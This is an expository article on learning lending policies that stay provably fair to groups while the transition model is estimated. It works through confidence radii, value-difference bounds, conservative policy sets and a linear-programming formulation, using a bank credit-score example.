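# Building sets of policies that are provably fair to groups when the transition model is estimated

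## What is asked of an agent that must treat groups alike while it is still learning?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to make a series of decisions by making them and recording what follows. Group fairness requires that people from different groups, divided by race or sex for example, do about equally well by some agreed measure. Researchers first developed it for single predictions, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. But decisions in lending, hiring or medicine come in series, and each one changes the situation in which the next is made. Earlier work found that a fairness rule that ignores this feedback can hurt the minority it was supposed to help. Building on that finding, *Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) adapts the usual definitions of fairness to series of decisions.

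Earlier work mostly assumed that the agent knows how people's situations respond to its decisions. The problem is harder when the agent has to learn this by making decisions about real people. In *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, such an agent can stay fair throughout its learning. One of their examples, a bank, is simple enough to illustrate all the definitions.

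### A bank, two groups and a credit score

Someone applies to a bank for several loans in a row. At each application the agent sees the person's credit score, a whole number between 1 and some maximum, and grants or rejects the loan. The score determines the chance of repayment, and it rises when a loan is repaid and falls after a default. Applicants belong to one of two groups, labelled high and low, and members of group high tend to start with better scores. A rejection doesn't change the score of someone in group high, but someone in group low loses points with probability ν. The idea that a rejection can lower a score comes from the loan model of Wen and colleagues, in which a rejected applicant may turn to more expensive credit, end up poorer and be less able to repay the next loan. Their model uses the same probabilities for both groups, but Satija and colleagues let them differ.

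Formally, this is an episodic Markov decision process (MDP), with states (here the scores), actions (grant and reject), rewards, and a transition model. The transition model gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and each group has its own. An episode is one person's run of H applications, after which a new person arrives. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "grant at 6 or above, toss a coin at 5, and reject below that".

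The bank and the applicant have different rewards. The bank's expected reward for a loan is ξI − (1 − ξ)P, where ξ is the chance of repayment, I the interest and P the principal. With interest of 0.2 on a principal of 1, the bank expects to lose money on anyone whose chance of repaying is below five in six. The applicant's reward is 1 for a loan granted and 0 for a loan refused, on the reasoning that people apply because they need credit. The agent maximises the bank's reward, and the applicants' reward is the measure of fairness. The two rewards are the same in some other problems, such as solving a maze, but they differ in lending, where an agent that maximised profit alone would reject group low more often and lower its scores further.

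Counting loans is practical because the bank always knows whom it turned down. Many other fairness measures depend on whether an applicant would have repaid, which the bank finds out only for the loans it grants. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study this problem in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. They leave out measures based on decisions alone, because the decision maker can compute those directly. However, the bank does not know how many loans a new policy would eventually give each group, since that depends on how the scores move.

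### From loans to a fairness gap

A policy's return is the expected total of a reward over an episode. A group return is this total for a member of one group, using the reward that measures fairness. In the lending model, it is the expected number of loans. The fairness gap is the absolute difference between two groups' returns under the same policy.

Some invented numbers show how a gap can open even when the policy pays no attention to groups. Let an episode have two applications, and let everybody start with a score of 5. The policy grants every loan at score 6, half of the loans at score 5 and none at score 4. Someone with a score of 5 repays with probability 0.8, scores move one point at a time, and ν is 0.6. The chances of receiving a loan are then these:

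| Loan granted at | Group high | Group low |
|---|---|---|
| first application, score 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| second application, score 6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| second application, score 5 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| expected number of loans | 1.15 | 1.00 |

The policy treats any two people with the same score alike, but members of group low still receive 0.15 fewer loans on average. The whole difference comes from people the bank rejected the first time who came back with a lower score.

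The first three rows are entries of the occupancy measure, which is the probability of being in each state and taking each action at each step. The return is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by its reward. This weighted sum is easier to optimise than the return written in terms of the policy, which contains products of probabilities from one step to the next. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) describes how to find the best occupancy measure by linear programming, a standard and fast method, and then recover the policy by dividing the probability of each state and action by the probability of the state. A fairness gap is a difference between two such sums, so it fits into the same calculation, and finding the best fair policy would be routine if the agent knew the transition model.

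Satija and colleagues count a policy π as fair if

|J(π; i) − J(π; j)| ≤ ε for every pair of groups i and j,

where J(π; i) is the return of group i and ε is the fairness threshold, the largest gap that somebody has decided to allow. With four groups there are six pairs to check. In the two-application example a threshold of 0.1 rules the policy out. Raising group low's chance of a loan at the first application from 0.5 to 0.54 would cut the gap to about 0.09 and let the policy back in.

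This condition is demographic parity of returns. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (Rezaei-Shoshtari et al., 2024) is among the later papers that use it. Only the total over the episode counts, so extra loans later can make up for earlier refusals. Valdrighi and colleagues instead limit the gap at every step, which prevents this. Whether fairness to applicants means an equal number of loans is a separate question.

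The closest standard problem is the constrained MDP, in which an agent maximises one expected total while keeping another below a limit. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a vehicle that should arrive as early as possible without crossing the middle of the road. In that example, one cost accumulates in one environment, whereas the fairness gap is the difference between totals from two environments with different starting points and transitions, so a mistake about either group distorts it.

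### What the agent may take for granted

Satija and colleagues assume that the agent observes which group each person belongs to and that nobody changes group during an episode. States, actions and steps are finite in number, so the agent can keep a count for every combination of them. It knows the distribution of starting scores within each group and how often each group appears. It does not know the transition probabilities or the rewards, but these stay the same from one episode to the next, so old data remain useful.

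The policy may also depend on the group, as the repair from 0.5 to 0.54 assumed. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to agents with several tasks and makes this dependence explicit by defining a separate policy for each group.

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that people do not affect one another. Under this assumption, a loan to one applicant takes nothing away from the next, which is tolerable for a large bank. It is less suitable for college admissions, the other example Satija and colleagues use to motivate their work, because places are limited and admitting one applicant means rejecting another. Their formal model does not include this link between people, and they leave shared limits on resources to future work.

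### Fair in every episode

Now suppose the agent does not know ν and, after a handful of rejections, estimates it at 0.3 when the true value is 0.6. It then computes a gap of 0.075 for the policy in the table, which is under the threshold of 0.1, and adopts the policy even though its true gap is 0.15. Better data would correct the estimate, but the agent can learn how rejection affects people in group low only by rejecting some of them.

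That is the simplest reason why trying out unknown actions, called exploration, can itself be unfair, but there are others. Agents usually explore optimistically, assuming that a poorly known action is as good as the data allow and trying it. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, examined which groups bear the losses from these trials. In their smallest example, two groups share one option that is worse than the alternative each group has to itself. Group A loses less than group B whenever the agent tries the shared option, so an agent that minimises the total loss runs all of its trials on group A, and group B benefits from the knowledge without bearing any of the loss. Raghavan and Slivkins (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, showed that the presence of one group can leave another worse off, and that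 in a certain sense no algorithm can prevent this. Baek and Farias find that case somewhat pathological because it depends on fixing the number of rounds in advance, which their own example does not.

Exploration also makes decisions about individuals partly random. In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) point out that a bank which explores may refuse someone its own model expects to repay, and may give different answers to two people with the same file. In lending, employment or criminal justice, that could be unlawful. They add that banks often have the least data about people whom lenders excluded in the past, so uncertainty is greatest for the people whom a wrong decision would harm most.

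A designer might accept all of this if the final policy is fair. Some of the theory of constrained MDPs addresses this case. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) presents an algorithm with a guarantee that the policy it returns, after enough episodes, is nearly optimal and does not violate the constraint. Another approach allows violations during learning but limits their total. Liu and colleagues list several earlier algorithms whose limit grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so going from ten thousand episodes to a million multiplies the permitted total by ten. The average violation per episode shrinks towards zero, but the total can keep rising as long as the bank keeps lending.

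Satija and colleagues make the stricter demand, which is also the usual one in research on safe exploration. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) tolerates poor performance during learning but requires safety in every episode. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) treats the same requirement, that every intermediate policy be safe, as the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general. The requirement makes sense in lending, where a fair policy in episode 12,000 does not help the person who applied in episode 12.

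Before each of K episodes, the agent chooses a policy based on the earlier episodes. A person from one of the groups then arrives, and the agent applies the policy for H steps and records the states, actions and rewards. In every episode, the chosen policy's fairness gap must be at most ε. Regret is the total reward the bank loses compared with always using the best fair policy, so profit that only an unfair policy could earn does not count as lost. The agent must also keep regret growing more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average loss per episode goes to zero.

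In the first episode, the agent has no data, so any policy it comes up with might be unfair. Satija and colleagues therefore assume that it starts with a policy (π0) known to be fair. The bank can start by granting every application. This may bankrupt it, but both groups receive H loans, so the gap between them is zero.

After that, the agent cannot be certain of being fair, because an unlucky run of data can mislead any estimate. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fairness gap stays within ε in all K episodes, where δ is a small number fixed in advance. This is much stronger than a separate guarantee for each episode. Satija and colleagues use δ = 0.1 and K = 20,000 in one of their experiments. If each episode separately had a 90 per cent chance of being fair, we would expect 2,000 unfair ones. Under the joint guarantee, if the entire learning process were repeated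 many times, at least nine in ten repetitions would contain no unfair episode. Read literally, the theorem of Satija and colleagues gives only the separate guarantee, because the words "for all episodes" stand outside the probability. But their proof establishes the joint guarantee, because it rests on a single event in which every estimate in every episode lies within its error bound. Liu and colleagues state the joint version explicitly for constrained MDPs.

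In the remaining one repetition in ten, the guarantee puts no limit on how large the unfairness is or how many episodes it lasts. The guarantee also doesn't cover what individual people receive. A fairness gap compares expectations, so under a perfectly fair policy one applicant may win the coin toss at score 5 every time while another loses it every time. Finally, the probability 1 − δ holds only under the model's assumption that scores keep moving in the same way. If a recession changes how they move halfway through learning, the old tallies no longer describe the current population, and the bank can be unfair even if its calculations are correct.

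## How wrong can the estimated transitions be, and what does that do to a group's expected return?

The bank that estimated ν at 0.3 after a handful of rejections had no warning that the true value might be 0.6. A margin of error on ν would have shown this, but the bank also needs a margin of error on the number of loans each group would receive under every policy it might adopt. Satija and colleagues first bound the error of each estimated probability, then work out how far all the errors together could shift a return. The method comes from Liu and colleagues, who used it for a single cost in a single environment.

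### From counts to a confidence radius

The agent counts its visits, N, to every combination of group, score, decision and application number, and records each person's next score. If the bank rejected 100 people from group low at score 5 and 58 of them came back with score 4, the estimated probability of losing a point is 0.58. These frequencies make up the estimated transition model. The agent also averages the rewards it observes for each combination.

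Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how often a frequency strays far from the true probability. With n independent observations, the chance of an error of t or more is at most 2exp(−2nt²). Satija and colleagues use the simpler exp(−nt²), which is larger at the error sizes that matter here and therefore safe. If t is √(C/n), this expression equals exp(−C) for any n. The confidence radius is therefore

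β = √(C/N), with C = log(4|Z|²|S|²|A|HK/δ),

where |Z| is the number of groups, |S| the number of scores and |A| the number of decisions. H, K and δ are the number of applications, the number of episodes and the allowed chance of failure, as before. Where N is zero, the formula uses 1 instead.

The product inside the logarithm comes from counting the possible errors and applying the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances. In the example with two applications and the scores 4, 5 and 6, with K = 20,000 and δ = 0.1, there are 2.88 million statements of the form "this frequency, after this many visits, is within β of the truth". Each has at most a one in 115 million chance of being false, so the chance that any of them is false is at most 0.025, a quarter of δ. Statements about the rewards use a little more of δ. Satija and colleagues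 reserve half of δ for a statement about how quickly visits accumulate, which they need only to analyze regret.

The good event is that every estimate lies within its radius in every episode. It has a probability of at least 1 − δ, and when it occurs, the bounds on returns follow by algebra alone.

In the example C is 18.6. After 10 visits β is 1.36, which rules out nothing, since two probabilities never differ by more than 1. After 100 visits it is 0.43, and after 1,000 it is 0.14. A bank with an estimate of 0.3 would need 207 rejections at that score and application before it could exclude a true value of 0.6. Raising the confidence level by cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.01 widens the radius by only 6 per cent, but halving the radius takes four times as many visits. Small groups have wider radii because they provide fewer visits. If nine applicants in ten belong to group high, and the two groups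 otherwise visit the same scores equally often, the radius for group low is three times as wide.

### Data that the agent chose to collect

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the number of observations is fixed in advance. For a learning agent, that number depends on earlier observations, because what the agent has seen affects what it tries next.

Suppose many banks each make one loan at score 5, where the true chance of repayment is 0.8. A bank whose borrower defaults never lends at that score again, and the others keep lending. One bank in five ends up with an estimate of zero and the rest with estimates near 0.8, so the average estimate is about 0.64. The average is too low because the number of loans each bank makes depends on whether its first borrower repaid, even though each loan's outcome is an independent draw with the true probability.

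Liu and colleagues deal with this by imagining that, for each combination of state, action and step, K outcomes were drawn in advance and each visit reveals the next one. The agent can decide when to stop visiting but cannot change the outcomes, so its average is always the average of the first n outcomes for some n up to K. If the error bound holds for every n from 1 to K, it also holds for whichever n the agent has reached, which is why K appears inside the logarithm. The effect is moderate, since without the factor K the radius in the example would be about a third smaller. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) uses the same construction.

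### One wrong probability, followed to the end of the episode

A wrong transition probability matters only if people reach the state in question, and only if the possible next states differ in what they lead to. The value difference lemma makes this exact. Let r′ and P̂ be any reward and the estimated transition model, and let r and P be the true ones. For a member of group z under policy π,

J(π; z, r′, P̂) − J(π; z, r, P) = E[ Σₕ ( r′ₕ − rₕ + Σₛ′ (P̂ₕ − Pₕ)(s′) · Vₕ₊₁(s′) ) ].

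The expectation is over episodes simulated in the estimated model. At each step h, the rewards and transition probabilities are those for the current state and action. Vₕ₊₁(s′) is the true expected total reward from state s′ at step h+1 to the end of the episode. The difference between the two returns is the expected sum, over all steps, of the errors in the reward and the transition probabilities, with each probability error multiplied by the true value of the corresponding next state.

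We can see why this holds by imagining an episode that follows the estimated model for its first few steps and the true model afterwards. Moving the switching point by one step changes one reward and one transition, and the expression in the inner brackets is the effect of that change. Moving the switching point from the start of the episode to the end adds up these effects.

The bank from the earlier example estimates ν at 0.3 when it is 0.6, and we assume it has everything else right. Its policy rejects half of group low at the first application. After a rejection, the bank overestimates the probability of coming back with score 5 by 0.3 and underestimates the probability of coming back with score 4 by 0.3. At the second application, score 5 is worth half a loan and score 4 is worth nothing. The error in the return is 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0) = 0.075, so the bank expects group low to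 receive 1.075 loans on average when the true figure is 1.

### Turning the errors into bounds on every policy's return

The agent can't calculate the error this way because the true probabilities and the true values V are unknown. But on the good event, each estimated probability is off by at most β, and V always lies between 0 and H. A transition can lead to |Z||S| next states, because Satija and colleagues treat the group as part of the state. The transition error at one step is therefore at most |Z||S|Hβ.

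Over a whole episode, this error adds up to at most |Z||S|H²β if β is the same everywhere. One factor of H appears because the agent can be wrong at each of H steps, and the other because one wrong step can affect every later step. Doubling the number of applications roughly quadruples the possible error.

Satija and colleagues allow for this by changing the reward. They define an optimistic reward and a pessimistic one,

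r̂ + (1 + |Z||S|H)β and r̂ − (1 + |Z||S|H)β,

where r̂ is the average observed reward, and they calculate each group's return in the estimated model with each of the two. The results are the optimistic return and the pessimistic return. The 1 in the brackets covers the error in the reward and the rest covers the error in the transitions. On the good event the optimistic reward exceeds the true reward by at least |Z||S|Hβ, while the transition error can lower the estimate by at most |Z||S|Hβ. Every term in the value difference lemma is then zero or more, so the optimistic return is at least as large as the true one. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that the pessimistic return is never larger than the true one.

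On the good event, the bounds hold for every policy at once, because the event concerns only transitions and rewards. We therefore need no union bound over the infinitely many policies the agent might consider. The bounds are tight for a policy that keeps people in well-known states, where β is small, and wide for one that sends people to states where the bank has little data. The gap between the upper and lower bounds is exactly 2(1 + |Z||S|H) times the total β that the policy is expected to collect in the estimated model. The true return lies between the bounds, so neither bound differs from it by more than this gap.

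### Where the bound is loose

The formula allows for a much larger error than the bank's mistake about ν actually caused. With a radius of 0.3, the allowance is calculated as if the probabilities of all six next states (three scores in each of two groups) were off by 0.3 and each state were worth two loans, which gives 3.6 loans for every rejection at the first application. The actual error was 0.15 loans per rejection, 1/24 of that amount.

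A factor of three comes from counting impossible next states, including all the scores in the other group. The estimated and true probabilities of changing group are both zero, so there is no error to allow for. Song and colleagues therefore drop the factor |Z|, giving each group its own transition model and adding only |S|Hβ. They also assume known rewards, which removes the 1, and their C is slightly smaller, at log(2|Z||S|²|A|HK/δ).

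Another factor of two comes from valuing every next state at H, although only one application is left after the first. In an episode of ten applications, counting only the remaining steps would reduce the allowance for transitions from 100|S|β to 45|S|β. The last factor of four comes from ignoring the next states' actual values and how the errors offset each other. Probabilities add up to one, so overestimating the probability of one state means underestimating that of another, and the resulting error in expected return depends on the difference in value between them.

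The table shows the effect on the bounds for group low in the same example, where the true return is 1.00. We assume 10,000 visits to every combination and, for simplicity, estimates that are exactly right.

| How the agent bounds the return | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted reward, counting the scores of both groups | −0.12 | 2.12 |
| Adjusted reward, counting one group's scores, with known rewards | 0.50 | 1.50 |
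| Lowest and highest return among all models within β, with known rewards | 0.97 | 1.04 |

The bounds in the first row add no information, since nobody can receive fewer than zero loans or more than two, even though this is a very small problem with plenty of data. Satija and colleagues scaled β down in their own experiments because the algorithm would otherwise have kept its starting policy for millions of episodes.

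### Tighter bounds on a single transition

Bounding the probability of each next state separately and adding up the errors gives a needlessly loose bound when there are many states. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) instead uses an allowance of the order of H√((S + L)/N), where S is the number of states and L is a logarithm like C. A formula of this kind bounds the error of the whole next-state distribution at once. With 100 scores and a logarithm of 20, √(S + L) is about 11, whereas the separate bounds add up to 100√20, or about 447. Constant factors change the exact ratio, but the allowance is still much smaller for a realistic credit score.

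Bernstein's inequality offers a different improvement. Hoeffding's gives every probability the same radius, even though the frequency of a rare event varies much less than that of a common one. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, use a version with the radius

2√(p̂L/(N − 1)) + 14L/(3(N − 1)),

where p̂ is the observed frequency and L is log(HSAK/δ), with A the number of actions. In the bank example, with 10,000 visits and the same overall chance of failure, this comes to about 0.008 for a next state that nobody has ever reached and 0.016 for one that follows one time in a hundred. Hoeffding's radius is 0.043 for both. For a next state that follows four times in five, however, the Bernstein radius is about 0.08, so it is worse there. The advantage is greatest where most transitions are impossible, as with a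 credit score that moves by a few points at a time. When the agent adds up the radii over all next states, the main term grows with √S instead of S.

Liu and colleagues also have a Bernstein bound, but it contains the true probability, which the agent doesn't know, so they use it only to analyse regret. In the version with observed frequencies, the radius can grow as data come in, because the observed frequency may rise. Yu and colleagues found that this undermined a step in the proof for an earlier algorithm, DOPE, and they repaired the proof by using a slightly larger radius that can only shrink.

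Yu and colleagues' main contribution is to replace a factor of H, the horizon, in the allowance by √H. The total return always lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most of the order of H². This variance accumulates over H steps, so the average variance per step is at most of the order of H. Although the value of the next state could swing by as much as H at any one step, it therefore typically swings by at most about √H.

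The number of states could be removed from the allowance for error if the policy were fixed in advance, because the values V would then be fixed numbers and Hoeffding's inequality could apply directly to the weighted sum of the errors. But the agent chooses its policy after looking at the data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* explains why this is a bigger problem under a constraint. Without one, the agent plans backwards from the last step, so the values it calculates for later steps do not depend on its data about earlier ones. A limit on the total over the episode makes the policy at each step depend on the estimates for all steps. The paper's algorithm gets round this by turning the limit into a penalty for violating it, choosing the penalty from a finite grid, and updating the model only when a visit count has doubled. It can then use an allowance based on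 the variance of the next state's value, with no explicit factor for the number of states, although its guarantee does not cover every episode.

These improvements appear when there is a great deal of data, and on small problems the constants can outweigh them. In the bank example, for a loan granted at the first application, the variance-based allowance after 10,000 visits is about 1.5 loans, while the cruder formula of Satija and colleagues gives 0.56. In the theorem of Yu and colleagues, one term of the allowance, 10,000H²S²L²/(N − 1), is more than 7,000 loans in the same example. Such constants were chosen for convenience in a proof, but an agent that relies on the theorem has to use them.

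### Working with every plausible model

The last row of the table comes from a different approach, in which the agent leaves the reward unchanged and considers many transition models. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning under uncertain transitions, describes an uncertainty set as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. On the good event, the true model is one of those whose probabilities all lie within β of the observed frequencies, so the lowest and highest returns among these models bound the true return. These bounds are much tighter because each candidate model's probabilities add up to one and its next states have their actual values.

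Much recent work on constrained problems builds such sets. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026), the set comes from a Bernstein bound computed from observed frequencies, and for a state and action the agent has never tried, it contains every possible distribution. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) calculates upper and lower limits on the probability of reaching each state over such a set. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an algorithm that first explores, then plans with the resulting bounds on costs and transitions, and proves that every planned policy is safe as long as those bounds hold. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* uses Hoeffding's inequality for costs and Bernstein's for transitions, as Yu and colleagues do. Song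 and colleagues' 2025 work on group fairness still used Hoeffding's inequality for the transitions.

Research on robust MDPs also uses sets of models, but often for another purpose. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) considers an agent that trains in a simulator and then acts in the real world, so the set surrounds the simulator's model to allow for differences between the two environments. The analysis assumes that the agent can sample a next state for any state and action. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) likewise assumes independent samples for every state and action, and it requires more of them as the smallest transition probability shrinks. If that probability is 0.01, the requirement is at least 19,200 times a logarithm for each state-action pair. A bank can't choose which states to sample, because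 it has to wait for applicants with the right score.

For a single policy, the extreme returns over a set of models are easy to find. The sets are usually rectangular, meaning that the transition distribution for each state-action pair is constrained separately. An algorithm can therefore work backwards from the last step, picking the worst or best distribution for each pair. The worst case is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that all the errors lower the return.

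Searching for a policy is difficult because the worst model changes from one policy to the next. Optimistic methods avoid this problem because the agent can choose the policy and a favourable model together in one maximisation. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025), for example, combines optimistic rewards and costs with a set of plausible transitions. But a policy found this way may satisfy the constraint only in the chosen model, and Satija and colleagues need a guarantee in the true model. Their adjusted rewards give much wider bounds but use the same estimated transitions for every policy, so the agent can still search for a policy by linear programming.

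## How is a set of policies built so that every member is fair?

The bank now has an upper and a lower bound on the number of loans each group would receive under any policy. To be cautious, it can assume the largest gap these bounds allow, with one group receiving its upper bound and the other its lower bound. If that gap is at most ε, the policy is fair for any transition probabilities within the margins of error. Before each episode, Satija and colleagues gather the policies that pass this test into a set, and the agent chooses its next policy from that set.

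### The conservative policy set

Let J⁺(π; i) be the optimistic return of group i under policy π and J⁻(π; i) its pessimistic return, both calculated from earlier episodes. The certified gap of group i over group j is J⁺(π; i) − J⁻(π; j). The conservative policy set contains every policy π for which

J⁺(π; i) − J⁻(π; j) ≤ ε and J⁺(π; j) − J⁻(π; i) ≤ ε for every pair of groups i and j.

Each pair of groups needs two conditions because either group might do better. Two groups give two conditions, and four groups give twelve. Song and colleagues call the certified gap an "optimistic" fairness gap. The term can be misleading, because this is the largest gap compatible with the bounds, so an agent that relies on it is being cautious.

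The fairness theorem of Satija and colleagues states that on the good event, when every estimate lies within its confidence radius, every policy in the set has a true fairness gap of at most ε. To prove it, take any policy π in the set and any two groups i and j. On the good event the true returns lie between their bounds, so

J(π; i) ≤ J⁺(π; i) and J(π; j) ≥ J⁻(π; j).

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

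J(π; i) − J(π; j) ≤ J⁺(π; i) − J⁻(π; j) ≤ ε,

where the last step is one of the two conditions for belonging to the set. The same argument with i and j exchanged uses the other condition and gives J(π; j) − J(π; i) ≤ ε. The fairness gap is the larger of these two differences, so it is at most ε. The argument works for any pair of groups, which completes the proof for policies in the set. In some episodes the agent falls back on the starting policy instead, and that policy is fair by assumption. The good event covers all K episodes and has a probability of at least 1 − δ, so with at least that probability the agent is never unfair.

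The proof holds however the agent chooses a policy from the set. The agent may pick the most profitable one after studying all the data, because the bounds hold for every policy simultaneously. The proof requires only that the bounds be correct, so it would work equally well with tighter ones.

The theorem guarantees that every policy in the set is fair, but the set leaves out some fair policies. Satija and colleagues also limit which ones it can leave out. On the good event, the certified gap of i over j exceeds the true difference by at most 2(1 + |Z||S|H)(Bᵢ + Bⱼ), where Bᵢ is the expected total confidence radius that the policy collects from a member of group i in the estimated model. A policy whose true gap is below ε by at least this amount for every pair of groups is therefore in the set. As visits accumulate, B shrinks for policies whose states and actions the agent has tried, and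 fewer of those policies are wrongly left out.

The returns in these conditions are averages per person, so the size of a group does not affect what counts as fair. But in an appendix on groups of unequal size, Satija and colleagues multiply each group's return by its share of the population before comparing them, which changes the meaning of fairness considerably. Suppose 90 per cent of applicants belong to group high and the bank grants everyone both of the loans they apply for. The weighted returns are then 1.8 and 0.2, a gap of 1.6, so the policy that the bank was supposed to start from would count as very unfair even though each person receives two loans. The fairness theorem does not need the weights, since the proof above does not depend on group size. The bank needs them only to calculate its own expected profit.

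### A worked example with one decision

Suppose the bank makes a single decision about each applicant and measures the return as the chance that the person is in good standing afterwards. The threshold ε is 0.15 and the allowed chance of failure δ is 0.05. The bank must estimate four chances, one for each combination of group and decision. For simplicity, it fixes the number of observations N in advance and calculates the bounds once. Hoeffding's inequality, with δ shared equally among the four estimates, gives a radius of √(ln(160)/(2N)), where 160 is 2 × 4/0.05. Because there are no later steps, this radius applies directly to the return.

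The bank has granted 10,000 loans in group A, and 80 per cent of the borrowers ended up in good standing, compared with 70 per cent in group B. The table shows how the result for the policy of granting every application depends on the number of loans the bank has observed in group B.

| | 2,500 loans in group B | 400 loans in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds for group A | 0.784 to 0.816 | 0.784 to 0.816 |
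| Bounds for group B | 0.668 to 0.732 | 0.620 to 0.780 |
| Estimated gap | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Certified gap of A over B | 0.148 | 0.196 |
| Policy in the set? | yes | no |

The certified gap of B over A is negative in both cases, so only the gap of A over B matters. The bank estimates the same gap in both columns, and with 400 loans it excludes the policy only because it knows too little about group B. More data on group A would not change this, because the certified gap would be 0.180 even if the bank knew A's chance exactly. The bank needs about 2,190 loans in group B to admit the policy.

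Alternatively, the bank can keep its 400 observations and change the policy. Suppose that 60 per cent of the 10,000 people it rejected in group A ended up in good standing. If it now grants loans in group A with probability p and always grants them in group B, the upper bound for A is 0.616 + 0.2p. The lower bound for B is still 0.620, so the difference is at most 0.15 as long as p is at most 0.77. This brings the policy back into the set by making group A worse off, without helping group B. If p is below 0.23, the other condition fails because group B might be ahead of group A by more than 0.15.

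With p at 0.77, the estimated returns are 0.754 and 0.700, a gap of only 0.054. The bank has to aim for such a small gap because the two radii, 0.016 and 0.080, use up 0.096 of the threshold. The same holds in longer problems. Each group's two bounds lie equally far above and below its estimated return. If we call this distance the allowance, the two conditions for a pair of groups amount to

|estimated gap| + allowance for i + allowance for j ≤ ε.

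A policy near the limit can also drop out of the set as data come in. If the bank has 2,500 loans in group B and only 60 of the next 100 borrowers end up in good standing, the same formula gives a certified gap of 0.151. The radius shrinks slightly, but the estimate for group B falls by more than that.

### Why each group needs a different bound

Optimistic methods choose a policy and a plausible model together, and require the gap to be small only in that model. Under this test, the bank can adopt more policies when it knows less about a group. With 400 loans in group B, the most favourable model puts group A at 0.784 and group B at 0.780, a gap of 0.004. The policy of granting every loan therefore passes easily, although the true gap could be as large as 0.196. With 100 loans in group B, the groups' plausible ranges overlap, so the policy would pass even if the bank demanded exact equality.

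Such a test is still useful because, on the good event, the true model is among the plausible ones, so the best fair policy always passes. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022) use a similar principle in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*. They want the bank to approve the same share of each group at every step, but they loosen this requirement by an allowance for error in the estimated model. The allowance, and so the unfairness it permits, shrinks as data accumulate. The early policies can still be unfair, which the conservative set is meant to prevent. Deng and colleagues add the allowance for error to the limit, whereas Satija and colleagues in effect subtract it.

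Satija and colleagues adapted a cautious method from Liu and colleagues that handles a single cost. It adds (1 + |S|H)β to the estimated cost of each state and action, and accepts a policy if its expected total with these raised costs stays within the limit. Overestimating a cost is always safe in this method because every cost counts towards the same total.

No such adjustment is safe for both groups in a fairness gap, because one group's return is subtracted from the other's. If the bank with 400 loans in group B used the upper bound for both groups, it would calculate a gap of 0.816 − 0.780 = 0.036 and wrongly regard the policy as safe. Using the lower bound for both would give 0.784 − 0.620 = 0.164, which exceeds the threshold in this case but is still less than the 0.196 that the true gap could reach. If the bank had equally many observations of both groups, the two adjustments would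 cancel and leave it with the estimated gap and no margin for error.

The method of Liu and colleagues carries over if the bank treats the difference between groups as the cost. Because the state includes the group, the bank can divide each group's rewards by its share of applicants, then count group A's as positive costs and group B's as negative ones. Raising every cost then raises group A's rewards and lowers group B's, which gives exactly the certified gap of A over B. A second cost with the signs reversed covers the gap of B over A. The conservative set therefore extends the earlier method directly, although tracking every pair of groups makes the regret analysis longer.

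### Searching the set by linear programming

The set usually contains infinitely many policies, so the bank cannot check them one by one. Linear programming lets it search them all, as long as it describes each policy by its occupancy measure. Let dₕ(z, s, a) be the probability that a member of group z is in state s and receives action a at step h. Let ℓ be the bank's reward and r the applicants' reward. If the bank knew the transition model P, it could find the best fair policy by choosing the numbers d to maximise its expected reward,

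Σ Pr(z) dₕ(z, s, a) ℓₕ(z, s, a), summed over all groups, steps, states and actions,

subject to four kinds of condition:

- **Start:** Σₐ d₁(z, s, a) equals the known share of group z that starts in state s.
- **Flow:** for every later step, Σₐ dₕ(z, s, a) = Σ Pₕ₋₁(s | z, s′, a′) dₕ₋₁(z, s′, a′), summed over all previous states s′ and actions a′.
- **Sign:** no dₕ(z, s, a) is negative.
- **Fairness:** Σ dₕ(i, s, a) rₕ(i, s, a) − Σ dₕ(j, s, a) rₕ(j, s, a) ≤ ε for groups i and j in either order.

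The flow condition requires the probability of being in a state to equal the probability of arriving there from the step before. Any numbers that meet the first three conditions are the occupancy measure of some policy, and the bank recovers that policy by dividing dₕ(z, s, a) by Σₐ dₕ(z, s, a). Nobody changes group, so none of the first three conditions combines numbers from different groups. Without the fairness condition, the bank could solve a separate problem for each group.

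Wen and colleagues had earlier written a program of this kind for exact equality. They add an unknown, c, and require every group's average outcome to equal c, which avoids comparing the groups in pairs. If a fair policy exists, their program finds the best one in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows only moderately with the problem's size.

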